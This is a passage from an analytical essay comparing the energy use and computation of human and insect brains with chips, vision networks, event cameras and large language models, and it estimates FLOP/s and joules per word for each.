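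The machine's figure depends just as much on how many people use it at once. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules (1.3 × 10⁻⁹ joules) for fetching them, about 64,000 times as much.

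At that rate, fetching 100 billion 8-bit parameters takes about 16 joules per token, or 32 per word. The arithmetic takes only about 0.06 joules per word at Rubin's 8-bit efficiency. If the chip handles requests from b users together, one fetch serves all of them:

energy per word ≈ 0.06 + 32/b

With one user, the model uses 32 joules per word, five times as much as the speaker's brain. It uses 5.4 joules per word when serving six users at once, and about 0.4 when serving a hundred. But serving more users at once makes each of them wait longer for the next word.

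A brain holds only one conversation at a time, but it doesn't have to fetch its weights, because each synapse stores its weight where the brain uses it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of the 170 accelerators can hold. A robot that runs a large model only for itself is a closer match for a person than a data centre is, and in that comparison the brain probably still uses less energy.

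### Where the brain's energy goes

Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which they make from glucose and oxygen. Lennie estimated that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. About half of them go to pumping out the ions that flow in at the receiving synapses, and a third go to sending the spike along the axon. But spikes account for only about 13% of the cortex's energy use. Another 38% keeps neurons and glia charged between spikes, and nearly all the rest goes to upkeep, such as moving materials around inside cells.

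In Lennie's estimate, each neuron makes 17,500 synapses, so a spike uses about 140,000 ATP molecules per synapse it reaches. *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells* gives an energy for ATP equivalent to about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per molecule, so each additional synaptic event uses roughly 12 femtojoules. A 4-bit FLOP on Rubin uses 50 femtojoules. Dividing the brain's whole 20 watts among its synaptic events, as Olin-Ammentorp does, gives 29 to 290 femtojoules per event. An additional event therefore takes little energy, but the brain uses a lot of energy on idle cells.

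Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy the cortex uses for computation, which happens as a neuron combines its inputs, from the energy it uses for communication, which includes sending spikes over long distances. They estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. In the journal version a year later, they put computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 35 times as much.

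The exact split is uncertain. Lennie's breakdown of a spike's energy use attributes more to the receiving synapses than to the axon, partly because he left out the insulated fibres that run between distant parts of the cortex. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) attributes more than half of the cortex's energy to synapses in most cases, while Lennie's figures imply less than a tenth. Still, if Levy and Calvert are even roughly right, moving information takes more energy than computing with it in both brains and chips. Jacob Cannell argues in his forum essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's wiring uses at most about ten times the minimum energy needed to send signals over those distances.

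The energy per bit also depends on the kind of signal. In the blowfly's retina, sending one bit across a single chemical synapse takes about 10⁴ ATP molecules, while a bit in a photoreceptor's graded voltage or in a train of spikes takes 10⁶ to 10⁷. Weak, noisy channels use less energy per bit than strong, precise ones, because each further gain in precision takes more energy than the last. Spreading information over many weak channels can therefore save energy.

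### Why sparse firing saves energy

Rare spikes carry more information each. When spikes are rare, the capacity formula used earlier for the retina reduces to

log₂(e / rΔt) bits per spike

where r is the firing rate, Δt is the precision of spike timing and e is about 2.718. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) uses this formula to show that a neuron firing a few times a second could carry up to ten bits per spike.

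Suppose a group of neurons fires ten spikes a second in total, with a timing precision of 3 milliseconds. On Lennie's figures, each spike uses 2.4 billion ATP, and keeping a neuron charged uses 0.86 billion per second whether or not it fires. The result depends on how many neurons share the ten spikes:

| Neurons | Spikes per second, each | Maximum bits per second | Billion ATP per second | Million ATP per bit |
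|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 65 | 25 | 380 |
| 10 | 1 | 98 | 33 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 131 | 110 | 840 |

Ten neurons carry 50% more information than one neuron and use a third more energy. With a hundred neurons, the energy needed to keep idle cells charged outweighs the gain in information. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* found a similar fixed energy use in real cells, about 20% of a photoreceptor's maximum consumption, so each bit takes less energy when the cell is more active.

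Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal strongly (ten spikes in a fifth of a second) at any moment. Synapses also seem to save energy. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* found that the receiving side of synapses that bring signals into the cortex maximises information per unit of energy, rather than information alone. The paper leaves open whether evolution selected for this or it is a lucky side effect.

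A digital machine may not benefit from this kind of saving. When the retina's filter turns a row of pixels into 0, −5, 5, 0, the neurons for the flat parts of the image hardly need to fire. An ordinary program still multiplies the zeros by the next layer's weights, so it performs as many operations as before. Some newer chips can skip zeros, which makes them more like the brain in this respect.

Early compression saves energy for the same reason. A cortical spike uses 2.4 billion ATP and carries about ten bits, so the cortex needs at least 240 million ATP to pass on one bit. The cones in both eyes produce about 3.2 × 10⁹ bits per second. Sending all of those bits through a single stage of cortical neurons would take about 12% of the energy the cortex has for spikes, so eight stages would use nearly all of it. After the retina's compression, each stage needs less than 0.1% of that energy.

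### What Landauer's limit can bound

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

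If every FLOP needed to match the brain corresponded to at least one bit that the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match it on any task it does. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

Landauer's limit restricts how much information the brain can erase with the energy it uses, but estimating the FLOPs a computer would need to do the same work takes a further assumption about how erasing relates to FLOPs. The limit applies only to erasing, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle compute without using the minimum energy the limit sets. A physical process may also take many FLOPs to simulate even if it erases little. A camera lens uses no power, yet the ray-tracing program described earlier needed 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to imitate one.

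We also can't learn much from the limit about how close the brain is to perfect efficiency, because the answer depends on which bits we count. Levy and Calvert found that a neuron uses about 10⁸ times the minimum energy for its computation. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's minimum at 2.37 watts and its use for computing and communication at 3 watts, which would make it 79% efficient. That calculation treats each new stretch of a neuron's voltage as erasing the previous one. At 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, 2.37 watts corresponds to about 9 billion erased bits per neuron per second, while Levy and Calvert put a neuron's information rate at a little over 7 bits per second. Most of those 9 billion bits can't be information that other neurons receive, so the 79% figure is a poor guide to how well the brain uses its energy.

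### Ten bits per second

The brain looks much less efficient if we judge it by its output. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that our senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, while our behaviour conveys only about 10.

An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded gives a similar rate and involves little movement. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and had to identify one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, which is 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. Other activities range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

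A brain that uses 20 watts to produce 10 bits of behaviour per second uses 2 joules per bit. A bit in a blowfly's spike train takes less than 10⁻¹² joules, so the brain uses little energy for each signal but an enormous number of signals for each choice.

The brain could still be doing a lot of computation. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes about the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. A chess player who takes a minute to choose among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per second, however much thought went into the move.

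The ratio of 10⁸ between input and output is also too high for a fair comparison, because Zheng and Meister subtract the predictable part of English from the typist's output but don't subtract the repetition between neighbouring cones from the input. Using the optic nerve's 9 million bits per second as the input lowers the ratio to about 10⁶, which still needs explaining.

Some people object that we take in far more than we can report, since a whole scene looks sharp and colourful at a glance. Zheng and Meister reply that this is an illusion, because detail drops off steeply away from the centre of gaze and we can look at any part when we want to. Others suggest that the brain absorbs a great deal unconsciously. In reply, Zheng and Meister cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised. Even if the kittens learned perfectly that edges now covered 40 degrees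 of orientation instead of 180, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation works for such simple statistics, but it doesn't show that everything we learn unconsciously is so easy to summarise.

Zheng and Meister are puzzled that the brain needs so many neurons for so little output. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of how monkeys make simple decisions, and AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, used 650,000 artificial neurons to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. If much of the brain's activity is unnecessary for its tasks, estimates based on counting its components overstate the computation those tasks require.

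They reject the explanation that neurons are so noisy that the brain has to average over many of them. The activity of a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. They estimate that a typical neuron conveys about 2 bits per spike. Retinal cells in awake mice convey 0.3 bits per spike, which suggests that this estimate is too high, at least for some cells. But if they are right about the cortex, noise alone is not a good reason to count a synaptic event as only a small fraction of a FLOP.

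## Do machines save computation by copying the eye?

Neural networks that process only parts of an image in detail can match ordinary networks with 1/4 to 1/28 of the arithmetic. The savings are largest when the important objects take up little of the image, and running time falls much less than the amount of arithmetic. These results bear on the objection that FLOP estimates ignore the senses, because if the eye's filtering and selection save the brain a lot of work, machines that do the same should also need less computation.

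### Looking at less of the picture

*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveNN, a system that starts with a blurry version of the whole picture. It then picks a place to look, analyses a small patch there at full resolution, and updates its description of the scene. After each glance it estimates how much another one would help, and stops if the expected benefit is too small. It learns where to look by trial and error, with a reward for glances that reduce its mistakes.

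Wang, Yue and colleagues compared it with networks built from the same components that process the whole picture at once. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, an ordinary transformer got 81.6% right with 15.5 billion operations per picture. AdaptiveNN did as well with 2.86 billion, which is 5.4 times fewer. With a convolutional network the saving was 3.6-fold. (Computer-vision papers usually count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so these totals would double if each counted separately. The ratios would stay the same.)

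The saving was far larger for recognising traffic signs in pictures taken from moving cars. The best ordinary network got 90.2% right with 76 billion operations, and AdaptiveNN matched it with 2.7 billion. Traffic signs are small, so the ordinary network does most of its arithmetic on road, sky and trees. In ImageNet pictures, the photographer has usually centred the object, so there is less to skip. All these savings are measured against the most accurate ordinary networks in the comparison. The last bit of accuracy tends to take the most computation, so the savings would probably be smaller at lower accuracy.

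AdaptiveNN chooses where to look, but its glances are ordinary square patches. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, tested nearly the reverse. Their system samples a picture densely at one point and more sparsely further out, as the retina does, but it picks the points at random from near the centre. They adapted two sizes of DINOv3, a vision model trained on ordinary pictures, to take about 4,000 samples per glance instead of 50,176 pixels:

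| Model and input | Billion operations | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large, full picture | 172 | 87.1% |
| Large, one foveated glance | 58 | 84.4% |
| Large, three foveated glances | 175 | 85.3% |
| Small, full picture | 6.2 | 79.4% |
| Small, one foveated glance | 2.0 | 70.0% |
| Small, one evenly sampled low-resolution picture | 2.0 | 69.3% |
| Small, three foveated glances | 6.1 | 73.5% |

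One glance takes a third of the arithmetic needed for the full picture, but the small model loses more than nine percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all of the saving comes from using fewer samples, since shrinking the picture does almost as well as foveating it. Three glances take about as much arithmetic as the full picture and are less accurate. Choosing where to look therefore seems to matter more than sampling the picture as the retina does, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

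Foveation could help more with larger pictures. A transformer compares every patch of a picture with every other patch, so doubling the picture's width and height quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of comparisons by 16. Blauch and colleagues calculate that 20 glances of about 64 × 64 samples take around a hundredth of the operations needed to process a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in one pass. They haven't shown that 20 such glances would be enough to understand a picture that size.

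Robots are a natural use for this, because they need quick answers and often have to find one small object in a cluttered scene. Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, recorded where a person looked while controlling a robot's arms through a virtual-reality headset. They then trained the robot to imitate both the movements and the gaze. The foveated version divided each camera image into 20 patches, small near the point of gaze and large elsewhere, instead of 324 small ones. This reduced the arithmetic in the vision network by 94%. As a control, another version used 20 equally large patches. These are the average success rates over six simulated tasks, with vision networks that had some earlier training:

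| Version | Patches | Plain scene | Scene with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, even | 324 | 70% | 45% |
| Coarse, even | 20 | 66% | 36% |
| Foveated, with a separate network to predict gaze | 20 | 74% | 51% |

In plain scenes, the coarse version did nearly as well as the fine one, so these tasks didn't need much detail. The fovea helped more when there were distracting objects. On a real robot, the fine version did slightly better in three of four comparisons, but with 50 attempts each, most of those differences could be due to chance.

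Foveation can also fail. In a task that involved hanging a package on a small hook, a version that predicted its next gaze together with its movements succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 68% for the fine version. The hook was at the edge of the robot's view, where the patches were too coarse to show it well.

### A network with an optic nerve

Engineers designed the foveas in these systems. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) instead gave a network a narrow "optic nerve" and let training determine what the retina in front of it should do.

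Their retina had two convolutional layers. Each channel in a layer applied one filter across the whole picture, and the number of channels in the second layer set the width of the nerve. The nerve fed a "brain" of zero to four convolutional layers followed by two layers that combined information from the whole picture. They trained the retina and brain together to sort small grey pictures into ten categories, such as horses and trucks.

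With 32 channels in the nerve, the model retina's output cells mostly responded to edges at particular angles, like cells in the visual cortex. With four channels or fewer, they developed centre-surround receptive fields, and the edge detectors appeared in the first layer of the model brain. Training did not reward the network for removing redundancy or saving energy. In a variant where each output cell could learn its own filter, the cells also separated into ON and OFF types.

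The narrow nerve reduces arithmetic only in the layers next to it. Going from 32 channels to one cuts the operations in the retina's second layer and the brain's first layer 32-fold, but the later layers perform as many as before. Accuracy also fell as the nerve got narrower, though this loss may be smaller in bigger networks. *Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?* (Harris et al., 2020) found that a tight bottleneck barely reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a standard 50-layer network.

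When the model's brain was deep, its retina's responses were close to a weighted sum of the pixels. When the brain was shallow, the responses were less linear and kept less of the picture, but they made the categories easier to tell apart. A brain with no convolutional layers recognised objects better from the retina's output than from the raw pixels.

The retina helped this small brain by doing most of the computation itself. For a 32 × 32 pixel image, a retina with one output channel takes about 5.3 million multiply-and-add steps, while the two layers behind it take 1.1 million. When the brain has four convolutional layers, the same retina accounts for about 2% of the total.

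Lindsey and colleagues suggest that real animals follow the same pattern. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse seems to detect predators overhead, and frogs have retinal cells that respond to small, dark, jerkily moving objects such as flies. In primates, the most common ganglion cell is the midget cell, which makes up about half of the total and roughly passes on the light at one spot. An animal with a small brain may need its retina to detect prey or predators, while one with a large brain may do better if the retina sends as much of the picture as possible.

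Comparing species can't establish that shallower brains need more processing in the retina, because frogs and monkeys also differ in diet and predators. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, avoided this problem by training networks with two to five layers on the same pictures. The first layers of the shallowest networks were more selective than those of deeper networks, and a simple weighted sum of their outputs was better at identifying the object. This supports the idea, but the networks were all tiny and saw only still pictures, so they couldn't have developed the retina's motion detectors.

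Retinas also differ with an animal's way of life. *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* compares nocturnal laboratory mice with a closely related rodent that is active by day. The day-active species sees finer detail because it has more of certain nonlinear channels, which arise from different proportions of cell types in its retina. So an animal can get a sharper picture by adding nonlinear cells, although from the networks we would expect nonlinear retinas to keep less of the picture.

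If the pattern holds for people, the objection that component counts leave out the eye is stronger for frogs than for humans.

### Cameras that report only changes

An event camera copies a different part of the eye. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the logarithm of the brightness has changed by more than a set amount since its last signal. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 100 to 120 units of light counts the same as a rise from 10,000 to 12,000, which resembles the retina's light adaptation. Each signal also indicates whether the light rose or fell, much as ON and OFF cells do in the retina.

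If nothing moves and the light is steady, an event camera sends almost nothing, which saves data but makes a parked car hard to see. *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) therefore combines an event camera with an ordinary one that takes 20 frames a second. One network finds cars and pedestrians in each frame, and another uses the events to update their positions until the next frame arrives.

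The pair can register a change within 0.2 milliseconds, as fast as a camera taking 5,000 frames a second. It sends 64.9 megabits a second, only 4% more than an ordinary camera at 45 frames a second. With the same amount of data per frame, a 5,000-frame camera would send about 6,900 megabits a second, about a hundred times as much as the pair.

Events also kept the detections accurate between frames. With images alone, the score for finding and locating objects, which runs from 0 to 100, fell by 10.8 points in the 50 milliseconds after a frame, or by 6.4 if the software assumed that everything kept moving in a straight line. With events, the score rose by 0.7 points.

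For each new event, Gehrig and Scaramuzza's system needs about 0.03% of the arithmetic of a competing system that reprocesses all recent events. The competing system was slightly more accurate when both used the same image network, scoring 40.2 against 37.6, but Gehrig and Scaramuzza's system scored 41.9 with a larger image network.

The saving in arithmetic depends on how often the car needs a new answer. Suppose 50,000 events arrive between two frames. Updating the detections after every event would then take

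50,000 × 0.0003 = 15

times as much arithmetic as running the rival once at the end. The method saves arithmetic if the car needs an answer after every few events, but not if one answer per frame is enough.

### Filtering inside the sensor

A camera could also filter the picture before it leaves the sensor, as the retina does. *Parallelizing analog in-sensor visual processing with arrays of gate-tunable silicon photodetectors* describes light sensors whose sensitivity engineers can adjust with a voltage. Each sensor's current is the light multiplied by the sensor's sensitivity, so the sensitivity can act as a weight in a filter. Connecting several sensors adds their currents, as in Sarpeshkar's analog circuits, and gives a weighted sum.

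*Single-device in-sensor computing for multi-channel multiply-accumulate operations* reports that a single off-the-shelf light sensor did all nine multiplications and additions of a 3 × 3 filter in one cycle. But the experimenters used an existing picture and converted its pixel values into pulses from separate light sources. The experiment therefore shows that the sensor can do the arithmetic, but not yet that it can do so while taking a picture. Each of these devices also responds to light slightly differently. *Neuromorphic Near-Sensor and In-Sensor Computing Enabled by Next-Generation Material-Based Sensors*, a review of the field, says that correcting for this requires considerable extra calibration.

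Even a perfect sensor of this kind would save few operations. Applying one 3 × 3 filter to a picture with a million pixels takes 9 million multiply-and-add steps, while the large DINOv3 model takes 172 billion to process a much smaller picture. The sensor would save time and energy mainly by reducing the data moved from the camera to the processor. If it sent a filtered picture with as many numbers as the original, it would save little of either.

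### Why the savings in time are smaller

The systems with measured running times all saved less time than arithmetic:

| System | Reduction in data | Reduction in operations | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large foveated DINOv3, one glance | 13× | 3× | 2.3× |
| Small foveated DINOv3, one glance | 13× | 3× | 1.4× |
| Foveated robot with a gaze network | 16× | 16× (vision network only) | 3.2× |
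| Event camera with ordinary camera | about 100× | about 3,000× per event | 3.7× |

The foveated systems feed fewer numbers into the main vision network, but they save nothing at the sensor because their cameras still record every pixel. The event camera sends less data than a camera that takes 5,000 frames a second.

The robot's vision network ran 15 times as fast with foveation, nearly matching the reduction in operations. A transformer suits foveation well because, after the first step, it can process 20 patches with the same kind of dense arithmetic as 324. But the robot also has to predict where to look and run another network eight times to plan its movements, and foveation doesn't speed up either of those.

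Event cameras are a worse fit for today's chips. Graphics processors are fast because they do the same operation on large blocks of numbers at once, but events arrive at scattered places and times. On a laptop processor, Gehrig and Scaramuzza's software took 0.3 milliseconds to add one event to its record of recent events, but only 1.75 milliseconds to build a record of 50,000 events together, which is more than 8,000 times as fast per event. They expect further gains in speed to require different chips, perhaps ones that work with spikes. Blauch and colleagues have a milder version of the problem, because their retina-like samples don't form a regular grid. A transformer has to handle the irregular layout only once, at the start, while a convolutional network has to handle it at every layer.

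There is less evidence about energy. Gehrig and Scaramuzza estimate 5.42 millionths of a joule per event by counting operations and multiplying by 1.69 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. This leaves out the energy for fetching data from memory, so a system that does a three-thousandth of the arithmetic could still use much more than a three-thousandth of the energy.

### The case for ordinary pixels

Compression also loses information that a network could have used. A transformer treats each patch, usually 16 × 16 pixels, as one unit of input, or token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, made the patches smaller and smaller until every pixel was a token:

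| Patch width in pixels | Tokens | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 82.6% |
| 8 | 784 | 83.9% |
| 4 | 3,136 | 84.3% |
| 2 | 12,544 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 50,176 | 84.6% |

They conclude that patches are a compromise to save computing power, and that networks should use every pixel when enough computing power is available. The same results can also support compression. The last row takes 256 times as many tokens as the first for two more percentage points, and most of that gain comes from the first fourfold increase. Even with the architecture used here, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, the computation in the last row would be hard to justify in most practical systems.

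Their results also show that using less data doesn't always reduce computation. A transformer that treated every pixel of a 64 × 64 picture as a token got 81.3% right. The same design got 81.8% right with pictures that had 12 times as many pixels but were divided into ordinary patches. The smaller picture needed 21 times as many tokens, so processing it took far more computation.

Ordinary pixels also have a practical advantage, since most trained vision models are built for them. Chuang and colleagues couldn't directly use the public models that other robotics researchers start from, because those models were trained on evenly spaced patches. They had to train their own on 60,000 pictures. AdaptiveNN mostly avoids this problem because its glances are small ordinary pictures. Engineers may therefore copy the eye's movements sooner than its uneven retina, especially since choosing where to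 look seems to save more computation.

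## How much computation do brains and machines use on the same task?

A current language model probably does less arithmetic on written work than Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain doing the same job. For recognising pictures, the estimates are too imprecise to show which uses more. Both comparisons use an estimate based on counting the brain's components, but the arithmetic the machine actually performs. They also exclude the computation used to train the machine.

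### Bees in a maze

In 2004, Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees to match pictures in a maze. A bee flew past a sample picture and then saw four more on a far wall: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. The tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. In three days of training, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits, and the matching picture was always an exact copy of the sample. Then the experimenters put up new pictures, and the bee had to choose the one of the same kind as the sample. Bees landed on the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

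Computer-vision researchers use a similar test called few-shot classification, in which a network gets one or a few examples of each new category and has to sort other pictures into those categories. In 2019, Lee and colleagues published a network that got 72.8% right with one example of each of five categories. The bees' 60% among four choices is roughly equivalent to 55% among five, so the network did better. But the bees chose from so far away that each picture covered only about 20 × 20 points of their vision, while the network got 32 × 32 pixels, and two of the bees' four categories look very alike.

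A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. If its cells work like human ones, the middle of Carlsmith's assumptions gives 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the synapses and 10¹⁰ for deciding when neurons fire. The mushroom bodies, where bees form visual memories, take up about a third of the brain, and a third of the total is about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses

4 × 10⁹ × 5 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per choice

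The five seconds is a guess. The published details imply only that a whole visit took less than about 30.

Scaling down from ResNet-18, a standard network with more layers and larger input pictures, gives a quick estimate of 2 × 10⁷ FLOPs per picture for the network, a thousandth of the bee's total. If the same ratio held for people, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would fall to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴.

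However, the shortcut is off by a factor of about 50. ResNet-18 shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width before most of its layers process it, and Lee and colleagues' network doesn't. Their network has four blocks of three layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters, and the first block works on the full 32 × 32 grid. Adding up the layers gives about 5 × 10⁸ multiply-and-add steps, or 10⁹ FLOPs, per picture. To do the bee's task, the network would have to process five pictures (the sample and the four choices), which would take 5 × 10⁹ FLOPs. The bee's total is only four times that.

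A factor of four is too small to be meaningful here, because the estimate for the bee runs from 3 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹² FLOPs per choice under Carlsmith's full range for each cell.

While a bee chooses, its brain is also controlling its flight, judging distances and remembering the way out. The bees were trained only to find identical pictures, not to classify them, whereas Lee and colleagues trained their network for exactly this test. Bees also scored about 60% when the right answer was an exact copy, so poor eyesight or wandering attention may have limited them more than any difficulty with categories. All this suggests that the bee used less than 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to make the choice.

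The bee is more useful as a check on the very high estimates. Suppose each of its neurons needed 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, as much as the convolutional network that imitates a rat's cortical neuron. A third of the bee's brain would then use about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per choice, nearly seven million times as much as the machine, and choose less accurately. Bee neurons may be simpler than the rat's, but if they aren't, nearly all of the extra computation must go into something other than telling flowers from landscapes.

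### Classifiers and the visual cortex

The same comparison for people uses networks that sort images into 1,000 categories. Carlsmith chose EfficientNet-B2, whose top five labels include the right one 95% of the time, about as often as a careful person's do. The network uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

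To get from there to a whole brain, you divide by the share of the brain that does the same job:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the classifier ÷ share of the brain credited with classifying

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a forum post, bases its estimate on CoAtNet-7, a large network that uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per picture. It assumes that the whole of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, does the classification in the brain. V1 has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so scaling up by neuron count at ten pictures a second gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

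That is close to the usual estimates, but a different choice of network or of brain area moves it a long way:

| Part of the brain credited | Share of neurons | Using EfficientNet-B2 | Using CoAtNet-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visual cortex (high estimate of its size) | 10% | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| All of V1 | 0.33% | 3 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 7% of V1 | 0.023% | 4 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| 1% of V1 | 0.0033% | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

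The results span almost seven orders of magnitude, and no fact about neurons changes between one cell of the table and the next.

The 7% comes from recordings of 307 neurons in monkey V1. The picture shown had a clear enough effect to analyse in about half of them. In that half, the picture accounted for about 28% of the variation in firing, and a model built on an image classifier could predict about half of this. Multiplying the three fractions gives 7%. Carlsmith treats it as a loose lower bound on how much of V1's work resembles a classifier's. But explaining 7% of a cell's variation isn't the same as doing 7% of its computation, and much of the remaining variation may be noise, or signals about things other than the picture. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's movements and to where the animal thinks it is in a maze.

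It may not make sense to ask for the right percentage. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The wheelbarrow does some of the horse's work, but "at least a millionth" isn't obviously a sensible answer.

The forum post also qualifies its comparison by listing things the visual cortex does that CoAtNet-7 doesn't: joining the views from successive fixations into one scene, building something like a three-dimensional model, and following how things move and change. The list also includes resolution, since the eye has 120 million rods and the network takes in only 512 × 512 pixels. That item seems mistaken, because the cortex gets its input through about a million optic-nerve fibres, which is close to the nearly 800,000 numbers in 512 × 512 pixels with three colours.

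Better performance can also take much more arithmetic. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues reported that the performance of image-recognition networks dropped by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places. A network that did better, though still imperfectly, needed about 100 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2. EfficientDet-D7 uses 300 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2 to locate several objects in one picture. That task is surely closer to the visual cortex's function than labelling the whole picture.

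Carlsmith allows for such gaps by multiplying the classifier's FLOP/s by 10, 100 or 1,000, though he admits that the factor of 1,000 is arbitrary. He assumes that between 1% of V1 and 10% of the visual cortex does the classifier's task, and his estimates for the whole brain run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He takes this as weak evidence that his component range isn't much too low, because estimates far above 10¹⁷ require fairly extreme assumptions.

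Older estimates for other abilities use the same method. Eric Drexler, who writes about the future of technology, assumed that speech recognition uses at least 0.1% of the brain and translation 1%. He divided the computation that software used for each task, 10⁹ and 10¹¹ FLOP/s, by these shares to get 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Kurzweil started from a program that locates sounds and got 10¹⁴. In each case the percentage is a guess, and if it is off by a factor of ten, so is the estimate.

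### What a language model uses

We can compare the computation a language model uses on a whole task with the computation a person's entire brain uses on the same task, so we don't have to guess what fraction of the cortex is involved.

At two FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses, a language model needs

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

The active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models are divided into sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The unused experts take up memory but add no arithmetic for that token. *The LLM Parameter Lie* gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

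A model with 10¹¹ active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹¹ × 100 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

The leading models of 2026 are probably larger, but their makers don't publish the sizes. Nesov (2026), an outsider, estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* that they have about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. He bases this on how many chips the companies had for training and how much memory their servers have. Speeds are easier to find out, because anyone with access can time the output. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 66 tokens a second for Anthropic's model and 75 for OpenAI's.

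| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (speed assumed) | 37 billion | 100 | 7 × 10¹² |
| Illustration | 100 billion | 100 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Nesov's 2026 model, at speaking speed | 1.3 trillion | 6.7 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Nesov's 2026 model, at 66 tokens a second | 1.3 trillion | 66 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 copies of it | 1.3 trillion each | 66,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

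Like the comparison of joules per word, this one assumes a speaking speed of 200 words a minute and two tokens per word. At that speed, even a very large model needs only about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If the model is three times larger than Nesov estimates, it still needs less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

These figures leave out some of the arithmetic. A model also processes input, which Nesov says makes up most of the tokens a company processes. An agent that reads ten tokens for every one it writes does about eleven times the arithmetic in the table. Servers also speed up writing by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check the guesses together, which adds arithmetic when guesses are wrong.

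Long documents add more, since each new token has to be compared with the earlier ones. Suppose the model with 10¹¹ parameters has 80 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide. In a standard design, each layer does about four FLOPs per number for every earlier token, two to compare the tokens and two to combine the results:

4 × 80 × 10,000 = 3.2 million FLOPs per earlier token

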